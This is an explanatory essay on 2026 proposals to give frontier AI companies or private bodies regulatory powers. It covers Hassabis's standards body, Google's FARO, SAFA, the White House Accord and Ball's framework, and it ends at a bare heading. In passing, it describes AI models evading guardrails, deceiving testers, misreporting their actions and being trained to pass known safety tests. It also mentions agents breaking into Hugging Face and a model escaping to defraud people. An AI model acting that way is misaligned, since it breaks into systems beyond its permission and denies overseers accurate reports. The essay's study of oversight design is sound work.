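# Giving Frontier AI Companies Regulatory Powers: How It Would Work and How It Could Corrupt

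## What it means for a company to hold public power

A company holds public power when it makes decisions that governments normally make and that the public has to accept. Suppose a private organisation funded by AI companies is the only body that can approve AI models for sale in the United States. It tests a developer's new model, concludes that the model would help an amateur attack a power grid, and refuses to approve it.

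The case is invented, but the organisation in it resembles one that Demis Hassabis proposed for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under his plan, these companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing method had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. He bases the organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other plans from 2026 give the power to block models to a different kind of body. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, wants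 a federal agency to have it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### The powers of a regulator

Regulation consists of six main powers: writing rules, testing, demanding information, licensing or blocking, judging disputes, and punishing. A government can hand over one and keep the rest.

Whoever writes the rules decides who has duties and what those duties are. In Hassabis's plan, the standards body would set and regularly update the benchmarks and scores that make a model "Frontier-class". A small change in a threshold could bring a company under supervision or let it out. Testing means measuring a product or a firm against the rules. In Hassabis's plan, tests would cover a model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and whether it tries to get around its safety guardrails or shows signs of deception.

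Regulators usually also have the power to demand information, because a tester who sees only what a company chooses to show learns little. FINRA's Rule 8210 gives it that power over brokerages and the people who work for them. *FINRA disciplinary action update 2025/25* (2025), from the compliance news service GRIP, lists one week's decisions in mid-2025, including a bar on a person who had allegedly refused to hand over information and documents.

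Licensing, the power in the opening case, means barring sales without permission. Judging disputes means deciding whether someone broke a rule or whether an earlier decision was right. Meta's Oversight Board does this for decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), describes the Board as a court-like layer that issues reasoned opinions. Abiri adds that such procedures can justify how Meta moderates speech but not why Meta should hold that power at all. Alyssa Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* points out that Meta funds the Board.

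Punishment ranges from a reprimand to expulsion from the industry. In November 2025 FINRA censured the brokerage SG Americas Securities and fined it $90,000, a routine entry in the monthly list that FINRA (2026) publishes. In 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*, FINRA filed 730 new disciplinary actions, ordered $75.6 million in fines and disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits), expelled four firms and barred 182 people. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, using a different count, found 552 actions in 2024 and 431 in 2025, with fines rising from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). By either count FINRA, a private body, takes hundreds of disciplinary actions a year, so the idea of a private body holding the harshest of the six powers is not far-fetched.

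### Three routes to power

The most explicit route is delegation, in which a government formally grants a private body a power it would otherwise use itself. FINRA holds its powers this way, since federal law makes it responsible for supervising its member firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and enforces the industry's rules, usually under a government agency. Hassabis's standards body would also be one.

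A government can also write the rules and punish violations itself, but license private examiners to check whether companies comply. Several plans for AI call such an examiner an independent verification organisation. It has the power to test and certify, and its verdict matters because the government attaches a consequence to the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a system of this general type, in which private auditors do most of the work and public bodies oversee them. It warns that without public oversight, audits could be done only for show.

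A company can also hold de facto power, the ability to make decisions that bind the public in practice without any legal grant. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) emphasises that private firms already decide which frontier models to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them. Some of these decisions resemble licensing. A developer that lets only approved customers use a model capable of breaking into computer systems is deciding who may hold a dangerous tool, although no law gave it that job. Abiri applies the same point to speech, arguing that the guardrails and "constitutions" (documents that set out how a model should behave) written by developers shape what users all over the world can say and find out.

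Governments keep some control over these firms, such as US export controls on advanced chips. But a legislature can amend or repeal a grant of power only if it made one. These firms' power was not delegated, so the legislature has to pass new limits from scratch.

### When a private body becomes quasi-governmental

"Quasi-governmental" has no settled definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) concedes that basic questions of definition are hard to resolve. It uses the word for hybrid organisations to which law or general practice has given some legal characteristics of both the governmental and the private sector, and counts hundreds of them around the US federal government, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae. This definition depends on an organisation's legal form. For the people affected by an organisation's decisions, a more useful test is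 whether those decisions bind them without their consent and whether they cannot easily leave.

Under this test, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is a club and not a regulator. A voluntary body like this can bind its members, but *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that it cannot bind a company that never joined, an organisation that runs a model on its own machines, or a person who retrains a model whose parameters are public. Members that dislike the rules can also resign and keep operating, whereas a brokerage that leaves FINRA must, with narrow exceptions, stop dealing with the public.

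Consent and exit come in degrees, so more specific criteria are helpful. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) identifies four conditions that together make private governance most dangerous to people's rights: the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people cannot get those decisions effectively reviewed. Size is not one of the conditions, and a very large company with good competitors and a working appeals process may be less worrying than a small one that is the only supplier of something a hospital depends on.

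Hassabis's standards body would start as a private association with unusually good laboratories and later come to hold public power. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. Once they had to pass its tests to sell in the United States, its decisions would bind every frontier developer, including foreign ones and those that publish their models openly, since Hassabis suggests that the framework could apply regardless of origin.

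### Corruption, institutional corruption and capture

Transparency International, on its page *What is corruption?*, defines corruption as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". Its first example is a public servant who demands or takes money in exchange for a service. Dobson Phillips, Dávid-Barrett and Barrington (2021), in *Defining corruption in context*, turn the definition into a series of tests, asking in order whether someone held entrusted power, whether they abused it, whether a private gain followed, and whether the public interest suffered. They add that the trusted role can be in a company or a non-profit as well as in public office, and that the abuse need not be illegal. So an employee of a private testing body who takes money to pass a model is corrupt in the same sense as a customs officer who takes money to let a crate through. An outsider who forges the certificate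 commits fraud rather than corruption, because nobody had entrusted that person with power.

Many of the worries about industry-funded regulators don't involve bribes. *Institutional Corruption Defined*, by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2013), describes institutional corruption as a lawful, systemic and strategic influence that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. By systemic he means regular and predictable, and by strategic he means that others use the influence to bring the diversion about. He compares it to a magnet that leaves a compass needle free to turn but stops it from pointing north. His leading example is the US Congress. In lectures that the University of Chicago Magazine reported, he argued that elected officials who rely on a small group of donors come to govern with those donors in mind, although nobody buys a vote. Institutional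 corruption can be justified under his definition. He says the *Washington Post* "corrupted" the Nixon presidency and thinks the newspaper was right to do so. Removing dishonest people can't fix institutional corruption when the people involved are honest, so, as *Theories of Institutional Corruption* explains, reform has to change the rules, the incentives and the source of the money.

Regulatory capture is narrower, since it concerns regulators and the industries they regulate. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Their best-documented American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until it was abolished. In a 1975 Senate hearing, Donald Baker of the Justice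 Department's antitrust division criticised the Board's wide discretion and how it used it, and said that regulatory agencies in general had used such discretion to favour the firms they were meant to regulate. Even here, Carpenter and Moss question whether anyone has fully shown that the airlines' own efforts turned regulation in their favour. They also say that people allege capture far more often than they prove it, and that an industry's benefiting from a rule proves very little about whether capture occurred. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence does damage but the regulation still does more good than harm.

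The refused model shows how the three differ. If its developer pays an examiner to change the result, that is corruption in the everyday sense, and an investigator would look for the payment. If the examiners are honest but their body's budget depends on the developers' contributions, the developers might use that dependence to make failing a model costly for the body. That would be institutional corruption, and the evidence would be in the funding rules and in a pattern of results over several years. If the developers campaign until the body drops the tests that their models fail, and the public is less safe as a result, that is capture, and proving it takes evidence of what the developers did and intended. The categories overlap, since both bribes and a lawful dependence on fees can be means of capture.

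### Klitgaard's rule of thumb

In *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, the economist Robert Klitgaard (1998) summarises the conditions that invite corruption as C = M + D − A, or corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. He argues that corruption tends to occur where a person or organisation is the only source of something, can decide who gets it and how much, and answers to nobody. He applies this to public, private and non-profit bodies. The formula rests on his view that corruption is a crime of calculation, in which many officials will give in when the bribes are large, the chance of being caught is small and the penalties are light.

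Klitgaard's formula is a checklist, despite its plus and minus signs. Discretion has no unit of measurement, and investigators cannot measure corruption directly. Taken literally, the sum also gives odd answers. A clerk who is the only source of a permit but must issue it to everyone who fills in the form has a monopoly and almost nothing to sell, yet the formula still adds the full value of M, for monopoly. *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, goes further and calls the formula trite, misleading and therefore dangerous. Klitgaard uses it for what he calls vulnerability assessments, which look for weak points in an institution before anything has gone wrong. In a later paper, *Addressing corruption together* (2015), he grants that a government cannot use statistical models to determine which reform will work in a particular place. The models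 support only the general advice to reduce monopoly, limit discretion, improve accountability, and attend to information and incentives.

Hassabis's proposed standards body would have a monopoly, because only it could grant a pass. It would also have wide discretion, because it would write and revise its own tests. Preventing corruption would then depend almost entirely on accountability, which in his plan means federal oversight and a board that includes independent experts.

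### The case for delegation and the worry about it

The case for delegation rests on expertise, speed and cost. Frontier models change quickly, and examining them takes specialist skill and long access to confidential material, which governments find hard to arrange, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. A private body can revise its tests every few months. Hassabis proposes quarterly updates at first, and he wants industry to supply most of the money because large-scale testing needs expensive computing and first-rate staff. Hybrid bodies can also avoid legal limits on government pay and staff numbers, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the reasons American politicians like them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that private auditors would keep any single institution, including the state, from holding all the power over AI oversight.

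The basic worry is that a private body may have the skill to decide without having the right to. The Congressional Research Service warns that a hybrid body outside the usual budget and management laws is often free to pursue its own interests, which may not match what elected leaders want. Wong notes that the largest companies tend to lead self-regulation and that governments sometimes turn the resulting rules, including the companies' priorities, into law. Good intentions do not answer the objection. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) grants that the people who wrote one company's constitution for its AI are serious, but replies that "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". Abiri makes a similar point about competence, noting that even when a system performs well, the people under it can still ask by what right anyone set its rules. Delegation by statute partly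 answers the objection, because elected legislators grant the power and can take it back, but a developer that decides alone who may use a dangerous model has no such grant.

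## Plans for a regulator run by the AI industry

Between June and December 2026, AI companies and the Trump administration worked on five arrangements for the industry to supervise itself, with a progressively smaller role for the government. Google and Demis Hassabis each proposed a private regulator under a federal agency, and the Treasury helped develop a similar plan inside the government. When the government's effort stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began designing their own body, with no official overseer. Six companies then signed a White House accord that relies on auditors the companies hire.

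### One model under Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026. In a hypothetical example of how it would work, a developer has finished training a model and wants to start selling it on 1 September.

Under Hassabis's plan, a developer would become a "Frontier Lab" if its model scored high enough on the standards body's benchmark tests to count as "Frontier-class". Weaker models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. Hassabis expects the title to carry prestige, which would give developers a reason to want it while the scheme is voluntary. That incentive would weaken once the body could keep a Frontier Lab's product off the market, and a developer whose model was close to a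 threshold might then prefer to score just below it.

The developer then shares the model at some point in August. Hassabis's 30 days are a ceiling, and he sets no minimum.

Examiners then test the model, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, government research centres that include the nuclear weapons laboratories. They might test whether the model can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it, or whether it gives an amateur useful help in making a pathogen. Those tests cover what the model does when a person asks, but to test for deception, examiners have to watch what it does on its own initiative, such as whether it tries to get round its guardrails during a long task or misreports what it did. Hassabis also wants the model to write out its reasoning in words people can read. Examiners could not otherwise compare that reasoning with the model's conduct.

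At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with the Frontier Labs, so developers may know roughly what the tests will contain. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write "held-out" tests that developers never see, to prevent overfitting, in which a model trained on the material in a test does well on that test without having the general quality it should measure. In safety testing, overfitting can make a model look more harmless than it is. For example, a developer that knew the 200 biology questions in a test could train its model to refuse those questions but still answer others like them.

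Hassabis names no consequence for failing the tests during the voluntary stage, so the developer could presumably start selling the model on 1 September anyway. Nor does he say who would decide that the tests were good enough to make passing compulsory. The compulsory stage would also require a grant of government power, which the US Constitution limits. If the model passes and a critical vulnerability is found after release, the developer would work with the body to fix it.

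Hassabis adds that the body could tighten the system if the danger grew, even to the point of "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is the largest power in the plan, since it would reach every leading developer at once, but he mentions it in only one clause and does not say who would order a slowdown, on what evidence or for how long. The argument for it is that any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, and Hassabis describes the industry as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. An agreement among competitors to slow down raises antitrust questions.

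The slowdown power would also matter because it is the only part of the plan that does not depend on a release. The tests would not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use, so a company could run a dangerous model internally for months, for instance to help build its successor, and have no duty to submit it. Hassabis lists control of "recursively self-improving systems" (AI that improves AI) among the problems on the horizon, and such systems could do much of their work before a company sells them.

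Within a week, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box had endorsed the plan, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed at a high level and that he hoped to have the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). They did not agree on who should have final authority, since Amodei wanted a federal agency to have it from the start.

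The Council on Foreign Relations published the most detailed critique, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, nine days after the essay. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. They accept that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable way to solve a real coordination problem, but they object to what Hassabis left unspecified.

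Some of their objections concern industry control. Developers that pay for their own evaluation resemble the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against industry control by having public governors outnumber industry ones, but the authors warn that the public governors' conflicts of interest can change over time and shift the whole board. They also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an American, industry-funded body as an arbiter of international standards. They think the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

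Their other objections would apply to almost any examiner. The science of measuring frontier models is unsettled, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. A body with early access to every frontier model would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA has never had this problem because its examinations do not produce national security secrets. Outside testers now see a model only when its developer agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Hassabis's compulsory stage would probably solve this access problem, but his voluntary stage would not.

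One proposed remedy would separate three jobs that Hassabis gives to one body. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use, and evaluation would be a separate function. This would give up less of Hassabis's plan than it seems to, because he wants industry money mainly for large-scale testing, and writing the standards probably costs far less.

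### Google's version

Google, Hassabis's employer, had published its own plan a month earlier. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the overseer. The board would be made up of independent directors and industry representatives. Google favors a private body mainly because it could pay market salaries and adapt quickly, while staff with security clearances could still see classified information.

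The invented model would face fewer checks in August under Google's plan. A company would become a member of FARO once it had developed a frontier model, which Google proposes to define at first as one trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Google considers that measure crude and wants a test of dangerous capability to replace it promptly. Until common standards exist, each developer would write and publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model appropriately. So in its early years FARO would receive a signed statement, whereas Hassabis's body would receive the model itself. Developers might have to submit their models to auditors for substantive tests later, once FARO had validated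 technical standards.

Google also wants three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. Companies could address the findings and propose a correction plan before the auditor finalises the report. The final report would go to FARO confidentially. Google says the limits on documents and publication would protect intellectual property and security findings. The security concern has some merit, since attackers could use a published list of a model's weaknesses. But the limits would also keep auditors from following a suspicion beyond the predefined documents and keep the public from learning what they found. Google does not say whether the final report would still record problems that the company had fixed. If the report left such problems out, FARO could not distinguish a developer that never had problems from one that fixed many during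 the audit.

Google cites a long list of precedents, including FINRA, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, state bar associations and the American Medical Association. It describes them as private bodies that write and enforce binding rules under an agency's supervision and "ultimate veto". The American Medical Association fits this description poorly, because state boards license American doctors, who can practise without joining the association.

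*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objects to how Google limits the regulator's job. Google's plan would give FARO the national security risks of frontier models and leave the harms of widely used products, such as chatbots, largely to existing law. The article argues that in doing so, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. The objection does not show that the division is wrong, since cyberattacks and harm to children who use chatbots may well need different regulators. But Google has a stake in the division, because it sells AI products to the public and would face no new general regulator for them.

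### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

The government had its own reasons to want a regulator, since its interventions in June 2026 had been improvised. New export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called the demands excessive. In July, a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop reached the White House chief of staff, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials and others close to the plan. The proposal would create an independent AI regulator that reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does.

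AI companies supported the plan because they wanted predictable treatment, and Wall Street firms supported it because they wanted to reduce the danger that AI poses to their computer systems. Both industries would take a larger part in setting the safety standards. The banks' role is a real difference from Hassabis's and Google's designs, because banks are customers of the AI companies and also likely victims of attacks that use the companies' models. A bank would have a financial reason to resist a weak cybersecurity test but less reason to care about a weak biology test.

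It was still undecided which assessments the regulator would require, who would pay for it, and how the SEC would oversee it. The choice of the SEC is the most doubtful part. The agency knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organisation, but its expertise is in securities, and in July both OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held.

The release of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, set off a fall in AI-related shares and strengthened both sides of the debate. Officials sped up their work to give the industry clearer rules. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, saw the model as a sign that America was "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of AI models.

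In early August the White House met the leading AI companies to settle how it would treat frontier models. The government kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Officials also drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that work stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. These explanations are compatible, since the executives' opposition could have cost the order its support. Both articles rely on the same report in The Information,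 a technology news outlet, and neither makes clear whether the draft order was Bessent's proposal or a different version. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

### SAFA, a standards body without a government

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

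According to 李, the plan would have SAFA support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how each company should carry out its existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, already does some of this work, but some of the group's members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

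Reports differ on how far plans for SAFA had progressed. The companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports a longer list of candidates for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and says the group had not yet formally contacted some of them. None of these reports describes a working organisation. The companies hoped to launch SAFA at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was no sign of a launch by the first week of December.

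SAFA's supporters argue that the risk is growing faster than the government is moving. During a safety test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed it. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators permanent employee-level access to Anthropic, which would partly provide the access identified as missing in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis. OpenAI still wanted government regulation too, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulatory body.

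Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no outside body, public or private, should govern the industry. Other critics think the industry should not be trusted to police itself. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it, as Stan reported. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry that kept competitors, especially developers that publish their models openly, from helping to write standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies had founded with Microsoft, doubted that another body would solve anything and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an institution.

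SAFA would be a weak regulator. It would write the standards that determine which models need evaluation, but the working group did not expect Meta or many open-model developers to be in the first round. Nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers, and a member that disliked a result could leave.

Accreditation could give SAFA influence even though it has no legal power. If governments, insurers or large customers came to accept only auditors that SAFA had approved, SAFA would decide who could examine any developer, including developers that never joined. The White House Accord created a demand for accreditation because it committed six companies to hire outside auditors but set no qualifications for those auditors.

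### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Its central principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Zuckerberg had taken a similar position against SAFA, and he called the Accord "a significant positive step" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

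The companies committed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, watching for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that hack into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and so would an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that managers fixed the problems. Because the first layer covers training, the Accord applies to models that a company has not released. Hassabis's pre-release tests would not cover them.

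The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is softer. The companies "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

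The schedule sets no deadline for auditors to start or finish an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an outsider had tested any of its controls.

The case for the Accord is that it applies a method used in banking and other regulated industries to companies that had largely judged their own safety. The National Law Review, which makes this case most fully, argues that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work, and that requiring effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The board committee also matters because a company may have a huge financial incentive to release a model despite an unresolved risk, and the committee would put that risk in front of directors whose job is to oversee management. The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

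The same article gives the main objections. The agreement has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no standard for auditors' qualifications or independence and does not require companies to publish the results. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories agreed on no single testing method, although they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore both announce clean audits of very different rigour, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Critics have also charged that the Accord protects its signatories from newer competitors.

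### The five plans compared

| | Who funds it | Who appoints the decision-makers | Who writes the rules | What happens on failure | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not stated; the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives | The body, at first in consultation with developers | No stated penalty at first; later, no US deployment | Not stated |
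| Google's FARO | Industry | Not stated; independent directors and industry representatives would share the board | Each developer at first, then FARO under a federal agency | The company can fix problems before the report is final; penalties not stated | Not stated; its model bodies answer to an agency with a veto |
| Treasury-backed regulator | Undecided | Not reported | AI and financial firms would take a larger joint role | Not reported | Not reported |
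| SAFA | Not reported | A working group was considering candidates | SAFA | Enforcement powers not set out | Not reported |
| White House Accord | Each company pays its own auditor | Each company chooses its auditor and board committee | Each company, with shared standards to follow | The company is to fix the problem; no legal penalty | No appeal process |

Who appoints a regulator's leaders may matter more than who funds it. A body funded by industry fees can still be tough if the industry cannot choose or remove the people who run it. Neither Hassabis nor Google says who would pick the independent board members. If the developers picked them, independent experts could hold a majority of the seats and still owe their positions to the companies they judged.

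The last column is almost empty. That does little harm under the Accord, where an auditor cannot stop a company from doing anything, but it would be serious under Hassabis's plan. A brokerage that FINRA disciplines can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Once passing was compulsory, the invented developer could lose the whole US market on the result of a secret test, with no stated way to challenge it. Secrecy also makes an appeal hard to design, because the developer cannot argue that a question was faulty without seeing it, and revealing it would spoil the test for the next model. The reviewer would need to see and understand the held-out material, keep it confidential, and work for neither the standards body nor any of the developers. Such people are scarce, because most of the expertise in testing frontier models is now in private companies.

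## Plans for private examiners licensed by the state

Hassabis's standards body would be the only one of its kind, so a developer that thought its tests unfair could not take a model elsewhere. Under other plans, developers could choose among several competing private examiners licensed by the state. The state would decide what results it wants, for example that models do not help amateurs build weapons, and the examiners would check whether developers achieve them. The examiners would design the tests themselves, under state supervision. No government has yet licensed such an examiner for frontier AI, so supporters and critics both argue from theory and from other industries.

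### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in a 2023 paper and call it "regulatory markets". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, their scheme would require AI developers to pay for oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to safety standards. Developers could compare regulators on cost and efficiency and switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to invent new methods, some of which would use AI. For example, a regulator might use an AI agent to try thousands of ways of getting weapons advice from a model, where a human tester could try a few dozen.

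Private examiners' customers are the companies they examine. A developer might switch to a new examiner because it tests more effectively for less money, or because it finds fewer problems. The licence should prevent examiners from competing by finding fewer problems, since an examiner can lose it if its customers miss the state's targets. That works best when failures are frequent enough to count. For example, cases of food poisoning would soon expose lax restaurant inspectors. But if the target is that no model helps anyone cause a disaster, a lax examiner and a strict one could have identical records for years.

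### Ball's framework, from licence to lost licence

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed version of this plan. Ball, a policy researcher who has also worked in the White House science office, counts Hadfield and Clark's paper among his main inspirations. Unlike them, he would make participation voluntary for developers.

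A legislature would first create a commission. Some members would serve because of the jobs they hold, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress and the president would appoint the rest. The commission would license private bodies that had technical and legal credibility and could demonstrate their independence from industry. It could investigate these bodies and the companies they certify, but Ball would not give it broad power to write rules, because he wants to keep out politics and mission creep.

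Each private body would publish its own technical standards for safety and security, and developers could choose to seek a certificate from one of them. The certificate would show that the developer met a heightened standard of care, which Ball wants to be stricter than the reasonable care required in an ordinary negligence case. The private body would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw the certificate if the developer stopped complying.

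In return, the developer would get a liability shield. If a criminal used a certified model to write malware that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the criminal, but it could recover damages from the developer only by proving that the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The shield would cover only tort claims (private claims for injury or loss) arising from misuse by others. If a model escaped from the developer's own systems and started defrauding people, the victims could sue as they can now. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

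Ball suggests ways to weaken the shield. It could apply in full only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and leave the victim to prove otherwise, or the protection could end. He expects that some developers would not join if the shield were weaker.

Ball justifies the shield by comparing AI to other basic technologies. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Courts also tend to ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and since intelligence goes into everything people do, almost any misuse of an intelligent machine is foreseeable. If nothing changes, he argues, judges and juries without expertise will write the first safety standards for AI, in whatever order cases reach them. The phone comparison is imperfect because phone companies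 do not train their lines to refuse criminals. Ball lists resistance to misuse and monitoring for illicit requests among the jobs for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. He would answer that certification can make developers do those jobs more predictably than lawsuits can.

The state's strongest power over a private body is to revoke its licence, which would end the liability protection of every developer the body had certified. In Ball's example, Companies A and B both choose the most lenient private regulator, B's model causes a major harm, and the commission revokes the regulator's licence, so A loses its protection too. This gives A a reason to avoid lenient regulators from the start. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and the commission could be reluctant to use it. If one lax body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose most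 of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball also leaves open whether developers would lose protection for harms that had already happened. If they did not, B might still be protected from liability for the harm that led to the revocation.

### Why Ball fears a central regulator more

Ball accepts that private regulators can fail, but he thinks a single government agency is the greater danger. He starts from public choice economics, which explains agencies' behavior by the incentives of the officials, lobbyists and politicians involved. Regulators of complicated technology tend to defer to the companies because the companies know more than they do, and this can happen without dishonesty.

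Ball worries even more about the other groups whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. These are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics, and one agency with authority over all frontier AI would give them a single place to lobby for rules that make AI slower or less useful. They might ask that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work, and Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. He thinks that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that a supposedly technical agency would let them avoid doing so.

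His other reasons are practical. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he doubts that anyone could govern AI well without using it. Congress also underfunds agencies whose work both parties support, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which uses outdated computer systems to enforce export controls on AI chips. Companies might also share sensitive information more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them. He concedes that hiring is not a problem unique to government, since the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited able experts.

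These arguments work better as objections to a large agency with wide powers than as support for private examiners. Ball's commission would itself be a monopoly, because nobody else could grant a licence, and the same interest groups could lobby it. He argues that lobbyists would have little to gain from a commission with narrow powers. But with such narrow powers, the commission could also do little about a danger that the private bodies had all missed.

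### California's SB 813

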